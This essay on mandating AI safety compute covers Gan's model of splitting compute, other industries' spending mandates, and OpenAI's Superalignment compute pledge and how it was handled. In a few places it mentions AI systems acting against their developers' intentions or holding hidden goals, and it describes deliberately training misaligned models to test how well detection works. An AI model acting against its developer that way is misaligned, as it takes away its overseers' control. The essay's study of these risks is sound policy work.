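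### Dividing the compute

The scenario covers the same period as the racing model, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. A single developer divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that

x + s + i = 1.

The reference case uses the racing model's 18 months and its compute split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. To raise the safety share to 15 percent, the developer must take 10 percentage points from the other two uses.

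Capability research advances at a pace of

φ(F) × (x × K)^ε.

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. F is the capability of its best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The term φ(F) represents the help AI gives researchers. With the same compute, this help makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. The exponent ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute.

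Gan sets ε at one half, so the pace depends on the square root of the compute used for research. If the developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the pace falls to about 71 percent of what it was. Work that would have taken 18 months would then take about 25.5 months if compute stayed constant. But the developer keeps adding chips, so it reaches each later stage with more of them than it would have had without the delay. It finishes after 22.1 months, about four months late.

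### Danger, lost services and a deadline

The model includes two kinds of risk. State risk builds up every month that an AI system is in use, because people may misuse it or it may act against its developer's intentions. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because training a stronger system is dangerous in itself. Slower research therefore adds state risk but not step risk. In the reference case, each kind contributes half of the total risk. Three quarters of the risk falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the developer crosses in the last three months.

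Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard. A year of research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard by nearly two thirds. Extra compute has diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute (it might come from studying models already in use), and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

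Gan imagines a regulator who chooses the split of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. The first caps the services that customers lose, usually at 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months. Gan assumes that the value of services also rises with the square root of compute, so the first cuts reduce that value least. Reducing customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent takes away 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value. The model has no prices, so "who pays" here means who loses services. The second limit is that no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

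### Customers or capability research

If customers give up all the compute that the cap allows, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and every stage arrives on time. Gan then compares taking one more percentage point from capability research with taking it from customers. Taking it from capability research would delay the finish by about three days but remove 25 percent more hazard, mainly because safety researchers would have longer to learn before each stage.

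Taking the required compute from capability research would still hurt customers, because they would wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when that research ends. How much they lose by waiting for the freed compute depends on how much of it they can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 percent when the research ends, so a delay loses them a lot of service. Taking compute from customers then removes about a third more hazard per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and taking compute from capability research removes about a third more hazard per unit of lost service.

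Taking compute from customers loses as much value as taking it from capability research if finishing raises the value of customers' services by 34 percent. Because that value grows with the square root of compute, this requires 1.34 squared, or about 1.8 times, as much compute, which raises customers' share from 35.2 percent to Gan's threshold of 63.5 percent. If customers can use more than that after the finish, taking the extra safety compute from them loses less value. If they can use less, capability research should contribute too. For example, if customers can use only 45 percent, the best constant split cuts capability research to 40.7 percent and leaves customers' share unchanged.

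### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent figure is sensitive to several assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% |
| Research pace responds in full proportion to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% |
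| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Value of services rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |

A threshold above 100 percent means capability research is the cheaper source however much compute customers can use. This can happen when cutting research compute causes little delay, as it does if research already has most of the compute or if the pace of research barely depends on compute. It can also happen when most safety learning needs only time. The length of the period matters much less, since extending it from 9 to 36 months raises the threshold only from 60.6 to 60.9 percent.

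The cap on lost services matters because each further point of compute taken from customers harms them more than the last. By the square-root rule, customers would lose about 25 percent of their services if the safety share were raised to 25 percent by taking compute only from them. In the baseline, taking further compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers only once that loss passes 30.2 percent, assuming that customers can use all the compute released at the finish.

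With the other assumptions unchanged, capability research is the cheaper source in every case once it takes more than 64 percent of compute. It is unclear whether real developers exceed that share. Gan used Anthropic's registration statement, a document that companies file before selling shares to the public, to estimate that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. He concludes that Anthropic should free compute for extra safety by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research itself, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent. Gan also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025. It would be hard to name the right source in a law if it differs between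 companies, and for one company between years.

### Why spend early

A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. A share that changes over time lowers it further for the same loss of services. If the developer devotes 25.8 percent of compute to safety for about the first 12 months and then returns to 5 percent, the chance falls to 52.1 percent. The best 12-stage plan found lowers it to 51 percent by starting with more than a third of compute in safety research and reducing the share in steps to 5 percent at about month 15. If the starting chance is 25 percent instead of 75, the equivalent plan lowers it to 14 percent.

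Early safety research is worth more because the knowledge reduces all later hazard, including that of the dangerous last months. It also takes less from customers, because the developer starts with fewer chips and less useful models. In these plans, customers give up all the extra compute. Allowing cuts in capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point at the 11.5 percent cap on lost services, but by much more under a looser cap. If customers may lose 69.1 percent of services, adding research cuts lowers the chance from 30 to 21 percent, even when customers can use all the released compute.

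The AI Futures Project would move the safety minimum in the opposite direction, from 5 percent to a level such as 25 percent. The two plans are compatible if the increase is complete before AI takes over software engineering. That is a good reason to start a pilot soon, because a minimum still at 5 percent at that point would be too low during the months that matter most in Gan's model.

However, the case for early spending depends on the baseline assumption that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast over the period but safety research no more productive. Gan shows that the safety share could rise relative to the customer share only if safety research became more than about three times as productive by the end. A tenfold gain, like the one he assumes for capabilities, would meet that condition but would not guarantee a rise. The model also leaves out the shortage of safety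 researchers, who might be too few to make good use of a third of a developer's chips.

### How far the results depend on the scenario

The AI Futures Project offered its 75 percent chance of catastrophe "for the sake of example", along with a guess that strict regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan interprets the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so the fall from 75 to 51 percent depends partly on that guess. The best 12-stage plan would end at 58 percent if the same pause reduced the chance only to 50 percent, and at 43 percent if the pause reduced it to 30 percent. The starting probability does not affect the 63.5 percent threshold, because it changes the hazard removed by both sources in the same proportion.

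In the model, safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. The developer ends with eight times as many chips as it had at the start, yet it learns no more per month from a 5 percent share. This seems wrong for experiments, which need a certain number of chips rather than a percentage. In one variant, Gan lets the part of learning that uses compute grow with the square root of total compute. The chance of catastrophe is then 59 percent without extra safety compute, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 35 percent, compared with 58 percent in the baseline. The change also removes one of the reasons for spending early.

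Gan assumes that the danger ends when the period does, for instance because an AI still under human control helps to align its successors. If state risk continued from its final level and fell only as safety knowledge grew, the same 14.5 percent share would leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The threshold would barely change, so the model's conclusion about who should pay depends much less on this assumption than its estimate of how safe the world would be.

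The share of compute assumed to go to customers after the finish can also distort the results. In one version, Gan returned customers to 45 percent of compute at that point, even though they could have used more. The best two-stage plan then delayed the finish by almost ten months, gave customers 93 percent in the meantime and cut the chance of catastrophe to 38.6 percent. He rejects this result as spurious. Delay seems to sacrifice little in this version only because customers get less compute after the finish than before it.

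### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

In the baseline, safety compute does not advance capabilities. In other versions, each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute would, the ratio used in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

With this spillover, a constant 14.5 percent safety share leaves the chance of catastrophe almost unchanged, at 58.7 percent instead of 58.1. But the developer finishes sooner, and customers lose less than the cap allows. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have required more safety research and lowered the chance by another 5.4 percentage points. In the versions without spillovers, not knowing how productive safety research will be raises the chance by less than 0.3 points. In the model, then, learning whether safety work advances capabilities is more useful than learning how productive it is.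 A fixed ratio probably understates the problem, because a developer under pressure would choose the safety projects that helped its products most.

### Rivals and records

The developer in the model has no aims of its own and follows whatever split the regulator sets. But in Gan's racing model, developers responded to a 25 percent safety share by speeding up capability research, which left their customers worse off. If a common rule had also held them to the pace that maximizes their joint profit, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 4 percent instead of 54. If only one developer slows to that pace, with the usual 5 percent for safety, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the chance falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three.

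The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would stop developers from taking the required share of compute from them. Under its full split, all the reallocated compute comes from capability research, and customers end up with more than before. By Gan's equation for the pace of research, leaving 5 percent for capability research would stretch the 18 months to about 33, three months past the deadline. The group assumes an effective 10 percent after counting spillovers, which would stretch the period to about 28 months, within the deadline.

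A regulator could instead limit the danger directly and let the delay vary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an earlier paper that uses the same model, finds that a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a latest finishing date only if it knows the least that safety research is likely to achieve, which nobody has measured.

Enforcing even a constant share would require better records than companies now keep. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but based the figure on best-effort labels from a single week.

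## Required spending in other industries

No country has yet enforced a required safety share, so the closest evidence comes from similar rules in other industries. India makes large companies spend part of their profits on social causes that the companies choose. Britain charges gambling companies a levy and lets public bodies spend it. Australian farmers pay levies to research corporations that their industries help run.

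### Two percent of profit in India

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 requires certain companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average pre-tax profit over the previous three years on social purposes. It applies to any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million (about $770,000). The permitted purposes include education, health, the environment and the arts. A board committee recommends how to spend the money, and the company can give it to a charity or run projects itself.

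The rule took effect in the financial year ending in March 2015. At first, a company that spent too little only had to explain why, and one that neither spent the money nor gave an explanation faced a fine of less than $6,000 for a full year. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) looked at 53 of the largest companies and found that only about a third spent the full 2 percent in the first year. Nearly all the others gave explanations, often weak ones, such as difficulty finding worthy causes in time.

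Even so, many companies started spending. Dharmapala and Khanna compared nearly 4,000 companies, some covered by the law and some not, before and after it took effect. The law raised the share of covered companies reporting any social spending by about 33 percentage points. Some of that rise may be better reporting, because most companies had not previously had to disclose this spending and the researchers counted missing figures as zero.

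### Companies already above the minimum

The 100 largest companies had to disclose their social spending a year earlier than the rest. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 of them.

| Spending in 2014 | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
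| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending rose by about 16 percent, but the ten companies that had been most generous cut theirs by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 percent of the increase from the other 45.

The law covered all 55 companies, so there was no comparison group, and the ten might have had an unusually generous year in 2014. Dharmapala and Khanna give two reasons to doubt this. If spending had just been drifting back towards the average of about 1 percent, companies between 1 and 2 percent should have cut theirs, but they raised it. Companies also clustered sharply at 2 percent in 2015.

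Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generosity had worked as a signal. Suppose a company spent 4 percent of its profit on social causes while its rivals spent nothing. Once the rivals have to spend 2 percent, the company might need to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly, so it may decide to spend only 2 percent. Columbia Business School quotes an Indian executive who said that giving had once built his firm's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance".

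Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that companies that had given voluntarily cut their spending on corporate social responsibility (CSR) after the law and spent more on advertising. According to *Should CSR be compulsory for companies?*, an article in an Indian brokerage's newsletter, The Daily Brief, these companies' CSR spending fell from 10.8 to 3.6 percent of profit and their advertising budgets rose by nearly 25 percent. This fits the signalling explanation, since advertising is another way to stand out.

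Jain, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing Beyond Compliance Over Dormancy*, dispute how much generous companies cut their spending. They followed 238 large listed companies from 2015 to 2019 and found that high spenders usually stayed above 2 percent, although the excess shrank over time. They also reject comparisons with the years before the law, because projects that earned a profit or helped only employees no longer counted once it passed. Some of the apparent cuts may therefore be projects that continued under another heading. However, data that begin in 2015 can't show whether companies made their main cut when the law took effect.

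Indian companies as a whole did not treat the 2 percent minimum as a maximum. According to The Daily Brief, total spending rose from 1.8 percent of average profits in the 2015 financial year to 2.65 percent in 2024, with two thirds of companies above the minimum. The evidence suggests that the rule raised total spending but led some of the companies that had been giving the most to give less.

That effect could matter more in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five developers each have a research budget of $10 billion, and one spends 20 percent of it on safety while the others spend 5 percent. A 10 percent minimum would make the other four add $2 billion in total, but if the leader drops to 10 percent, its $1 billion cut cancels half of that gain. The lost spending may also be more useful than the spending the rule adds, since a company that spends voluntarily has less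 reason to pad its total with work of little value.

A law could forbid developers from spending a smaller share on safety than they have in the past. But a developer that expected such a law would have reason to keep its safety spending low beforehand. Publishing each company's share seems safer, because a developer could still earn a reputation for exceeding the minimum if outsiders trusted the figures.

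### What counts as social spending

India's rules exclude spending that a company would have made in the normal course of business and spending needed to comply with other laws. The first exclusion helps prevent companies from relabelling ordinary business spending when the required spending is unrelated to their business, as when a cement company pays for a school. It would work badly for a frontier developer, whose normal business includes testing and correcting its models. Excluding that work would rule out much of the research that only the developer can do, but including it would let the developer count tests it had already planned. The second exclusion would be easier to copy, and would prevent a developer from counting safety tests that another law already required.

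Profit would also be a poor basis for an AI rule. Under a rule like India's, which exempts companies that make a loss, a developer that spent more than it earned would owe nothing. A profitable developer could reduce what it owed by spending more on capability research. The Daily Brief describes a study by Gangopadhyay and Homroy, which found that an unusual number of Indian companies reported profits just below the legal threshold and that companies near it raised their research spending to reduce their reported profit. These companies also filed more patents, a side effect that would be less welcome if the patents were for more powerful AI. Dharmapala and Khanna had found no clear sign of clustering below the threshold in the law's first year.

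Indian companies have also brought much of their social spending in-house. The Daily Brief reports that the share of companies using outside organisations to run projects fell from 78 percent in the 2020 financial year to 28 percent. It says companies turned to their own foundations because they struggled to find trustworthy charities. The change leaves fewer outsiders who know what the money paid for, though it doesn't prove that companies relabelled other spending.

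*Beyond disclosure* (2026) offers some evidence that oversight matters. It compares Indian companies with similar companies abroad and finds that the Indian companies' environmental and social ratings improved after the law, but only at companies that substantially increased their spending and set up independent, expert committees. Companies that cared more about the work may have chosen better committees, so the committees may not explain all of the improvement. A frontier developer could have a similar committee approve what it counted as safety research, but the members would need to see secret training methods.

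### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling companies used to make voluntary payments for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Their licences required a yearly contribution, but the money went to organisations outside government, often charities that depended on the industry. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the industry, puts the total at about £6 million a year in the 2010s. It argues that the companies favoured organisations that taught people to gamble responsibly and focused less on addictive products.

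A compulsory levy replaced these payments in April 2025. Online operators pay 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, the amount customers stake minus the amount they win. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, and some smaller categories pay 0.2 or 0.1 percent, according to *Statutory gambling levy*, the government's guidance. An online company that kept £1 billion of its customers' stakes would owe £11 million, whether or not it made a profit.

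Murray told Parliament that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year (*Tuesday 2nd December 2025*, 2025). That is about 20 times LabourList's earlier figure, but the comparison overstates the levy's effect because voluntary payments had grown in the meantime. According to LabourList, industry-approved funding for one charity, GamCare, had reached tens of millions of pounds by 2025.

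The government divides the money by a fixed formula, with 50 percent for treatment, 30 percent for prevention and 20 percent for research. The research share came to £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. The companies do not choose the research projects. Most of the research money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, which plans to spend £20 million to £25 million a year for five years. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, has £2.8 million for its own research in 2026–27.

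By August 2026 UKRI had funded a national research centre, 19 partnerships between universities and other organisations, and 32 quick reviews of existing evidence. It is too early to judge what they have achieved. But a gambling company would clearly have little reason to fund some of the work, such as a review of restrictions on gambling marketing and a survey of the evidence on how commercial practices contribute to harm. An AI levy could also have high additionality, because it could pay for research that AI companies have little reason to fund, such as work that might show a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

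Arguments about the companies' influence continued after they lost control of the money. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reported that academics and campaigners feared the plans for the £10 million research centre would steer researchers towards topics that suited the industry. LabourList complained that the health department's prevention fund had turned away independent charities while accepting established ones with healthy reserves from years of industry money. The fund has since grown to 40 organisations, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). An AI levy would face similar disputes, because many experienced safety researchers have worked for the companies that would pay it.

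The change also disrupted existing work. GambleAware, a charity that had distributed much of the voluntary money, closed on 31 March 2026. It warned MPs of a fragmented system and late funding decisions in its *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (Beyond the Vote, 2026). NHS England took over funding treatment in England the next day, although the government is dismantling NHS England too (SBC News, 2026). If an AI levy led developers to stop their existing donations, a small safety organisation might run out of money before the public fund made its first grant. Starting the grants before the donations end would reduce that risk.

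### Research that needs the companies' data

Money from the levy does not give researchers access to gambling companies' data on their customers. SBC News (2025) reported in May that a committee of MPs was worried about how much data the companies collect on people's online gambling and about unequal access to it. Around that time, the Gambling Commission was designing a pilot in which a few companies would supply daily records of bets, deposits and losses, but it was not yet receiving them.

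This problem would be more serious for an AI levy. Gambling researchers who lack company records can still survey gamblers or study bank data. But researchers who want to know whether a developer's newest model has hidden goals may need the model itself and details of how the company trained it, and open models are only a partial substitute.

A levy could come with a legal duty to give approved researchers access, perhaps on the developer's own premises so that the model never leaves. This would return some control to the developer, whose staff could delay a request or provide an older version of the model, so the law would need deadlines and someone to settle disputes. Alternatively, the government could require developers to do the research that depends on their secrets and fund everything else through a levy, including the training of new researchers.

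### Australian farm levies

Australia gives the people who pay a levy much of the control over it. It has 15 rural research and development corporations, which serve industries such as grain, wool and fishing. Producers usually pay a compulsory levy on what they sell, and for most grain growers the research part is about 1 percent of the crop's value. The federal government generally matches each corporation's research spending dollar for dollar, up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output.

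Five of the corporations are public bodies, and the other ten are companies owned by their industries. Woolgrowers vote on their levy rate every three years, which helps explain why farmers accept a compulsory charge. No single farm could afford to breed a new variety of wheat, and a farmer loses little when a neighbour grows it too, because both sell into a large market.

Estimates of the returns are high, but they mostly come from bodies with a stake in the system. Evaluations commissioned by the corporations have reported benefits worth several times the cost. The agriculture department's research bureau, ABARES, has estimated that a dollar spent on agricultural research, including research outside the corporations, returns almost $8 to farmers over ten years. Neither kind of estimate shows how much of the research would have happened anyway. The Productivity Commission, the government's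 independent economic adviser, examined that question in 2011 and concluded that the public was paying for much research that farmers had sound financial reasons to fund themselves. It recommended halving the limit on matching money, but the government declined.

A research fund run by AI developers would probably support work that all of them could use, which would bring their spending closer to the joint-profit standard. It would have much less reason to support research that mainly benefited the public, just as a corporation run for farmers has more reason to study crop yields than pollution downstream. Developers would also find it harder to agree than farmers do, because each competes directly with the few others paying into the fund and might vote against a project that would help a rival more than itself. Matching such a fund with public money would strengthen the Productivity Commission's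 objection, because the largest AI developers can afford research far beyond any farm's means.

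## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

A voluntary pledge, unlike a levy, has no law behind it, so much depends on what the company's words mean. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for safety on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. For this work OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

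The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To do this, it needed a way to train the system on work that people can't easily judge, for example by having other AI systems help judge it. The team would check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

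Little of this research would have helped OpenAI sell ChatGPT in 2023. It was exploratory, long-term work that OpenAI meant to share, the kind companies have the least reason to fund. The pledge is therefore a good test of whether a promise can make up for a weak incentive.

### What the wording left open

OpenAI did not specify the unit of compute. Compute can be measured in chips, hours of chip time, calculations or money, and a company can "secure" chips that it won't receive for years. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips running in July 2023 and contracts for another 400,000, the pledge would amount to 20,000 chips if only the running ones counted and 100,000 if all of them did.

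The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, and not what it bought later. People tended to omit this qualifier. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and later press accounts often describe the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power.

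The schedule was also unclear. In a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

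To compare these readings, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total tripled every year, to 300, then 900, then 2,700 units. The tripling is an assumption, not a record of OpenAI's growth. The table shows the units that safety would receive under each reading, with their share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
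|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |
| 20% of all compute, old and new | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

A casual reader would probably have expected the last row, although the words "to date" rule it out. It provides ten times as much compute as the most generous of the three readings in Kahn's article and 40 times as much as the other two. Even 20 units every year would be under 7 percent of the company's compute after one year of growth and about 2 percent after two.

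OpenAI could have had a good reason to use most of the compute late. A team that is still looking for a training method needs chips for experiments, but it needs far more once it has an automated researcher to run. In Gan's model, however, the best plans involve heavy spending on safety at the start. OpenAI published no schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether it planned to use the compute later or had decided not to use it.

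The post was also ambiguous about who would get the compute. OpenAI mentioned the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence at the start. Later, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. On a close reading, OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to one team. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and reducing misuse, bias and other risks.

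Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for checking whether it kept the pledge. OpenAI said a solution from the research would have to convince the machine learning and safety community, but it set no similar outside test for the compute and promised no audit or regular figures.

### What the team received

By May 2024 the team no longer existed. Sutskever left OpenAI that month, Leike resigned two days later, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would reassign them.

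Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

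All of these sources were anonymous. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares in the company. The second fear had some basis, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it and would change the paperwork. The anonymity is understandable, but it prevents readers from judging how much each person knew. Six people would be a large part of a team of 25, but Kahn describes them only as familiar with the team's work, so some may not have been members.

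Leike publicly made a milder claim. He posted that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and "sometimes we were struggling for compute". As co-leader he was well placed to know, and he had just given up his job. But he gave no percentage and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge, so his posts are better evidence of a shortage than of any particular figure.

The most specific figure came two years later, from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to a summary by Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the reporters found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. They discussed the investigation on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and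 Andrew Marantz*).

The size of the shortfall depends on what the 1 or 2 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team received 1 or 2 of the 100 units in the illustration, far short of 20 and also short of the 5 required if the pledge meant 5 percent a year. If it is a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, the shortfall may be smaller. With smooth growth, the total would have reached a rate of about 250 units a year by May 2024, and 2 percent of that is 5 units. But the age of the team's hardware would make the shortfall larger. If an old chip did a third as many calculations as the average one, 2 percent of the chips would do only about 0.7 percent of the calculations.

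There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team 20 percent in the first year, but weaker evidence that it broke the literal pledge, because a company that planned to provide most of the compute later would also have given the team very little in the first year. But such a company would have had less reason to keep refusing the team's requests when its use was so far below the eventual total.

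### Testimony in the Musk trial

Some of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had become more focused on products and less on research. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her view that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without the kind of work her team and Superalignment did. She had no role in leading Superalignment, and the article gives no figure for that team's compute. According to the article, OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband Superalignment, but Kahn had reported the team's disbanding seven months earlier. Kahn's date is more likely to be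 right because he was writing within days of the event.

On cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of compute but thought it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's own plan for Superalignment did call for large amounts of compute, at least in the later stages. As her answer illustrates, the number of chips is only an indirect measure of how seriously a company takes safety.

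Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. His testimony confirms that he considered the work important, but not how much compute the company gave it. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Since the case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission and its conversion into a business, the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promise on compute.

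### Counting safety work across the company

OpenAI gave its defence in the summer of 2024, after five US senators had asked about the pledge. In *Letter to OpenAI*, from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company maintained that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for a single team. Altman posted the next day that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to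 provide the US government early access*. His post called it at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" and left out "secured to date", so it did not correct anyone who had misread the pledge in 2023.

OpenAI's 2023 post said that many teams would contribute, so a low figure for Superalignment doesn't prove a low figure for the whole effort. If another group had been using 15 units to study how to align superintelligence, OpenAI could fairly have counted them. But none of Kahn's sources described such a group, and OpenAI, which could have pointed to one, did not respond to his questions.

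The weaker part of the defence is the move from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety", because the wider definition makes it easy to relabel existing work as part of the pledge. OpenAI already had staff working to make ChatGPT safer, and in 2023 it had presented the new team's work as additional to theirs. Suppose the pledge came to 20 units of compute a year and the existing work used 15. If the pledge covered only superintelligence alignment, OpenAI would have to find 20 units for it. If the pledge covered all safety work, OpenAI could count the 15 units and find 5 more, and if the existing work already used 20, it could keep its promise without changing anything.

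The reorganisation also made the promise harder to check. OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes defended the change in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people building the main models may have more influence on them. But the team's budget had been the only figure anyone could compare with the 20 percent, and after the move there was no longer a separate team with its own budget.

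Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism by stressing rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. That may be a sensible research strategy, but it shifts effort from the work the pledge was for to work a company must do anyway before releasing a product. In the New Yorker investigation, Altman spoke of continuing to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a description that could cover almost any work.

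Tech Brew also repeats an exchange in which the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety and an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This is weak evidence, because the representative may not have recognised the term, and OpenAI has continued to publish alignment research and later gave money to the Alignment Project.

### What the team produced

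The team published its best-known paper in December 2023. Kahn summarises it as getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, and found that GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model. This is encouraging because it suggests that an imperfect supervisor can draw out abilities it lacks. It does not show that the method would work with human supervisors, who may make different kinds of mistakes.

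In the same month, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme for outside research on superintelligence alignment. This promise is easier to check than one of internal compute, because it is in dollars and the people expecting the money will complain if it doesn't arrive. The grants may also have added more research per dollar, since many academic groups have no other way to pay for the work. But they were not a substitute for the compute, because outside researchers could not use them to study OpenAI's unreleased models from the inside.

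It is hard to say how much of the team's work happened because of the pledge. Leike posted at the launch that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. These researchers already had some compute and would presumably have kept publishing as the alignment team. The pledge added compute only if they received more than the ordinary quarterly budget would have given them.

The announcement may have done more to increase the number of safety researchers than the amount of compute they had. OpenAI appealed to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment and brought in researchers from its other teams. A researcher who moves into safety adds to the field even if her requests for compute are denied, though one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

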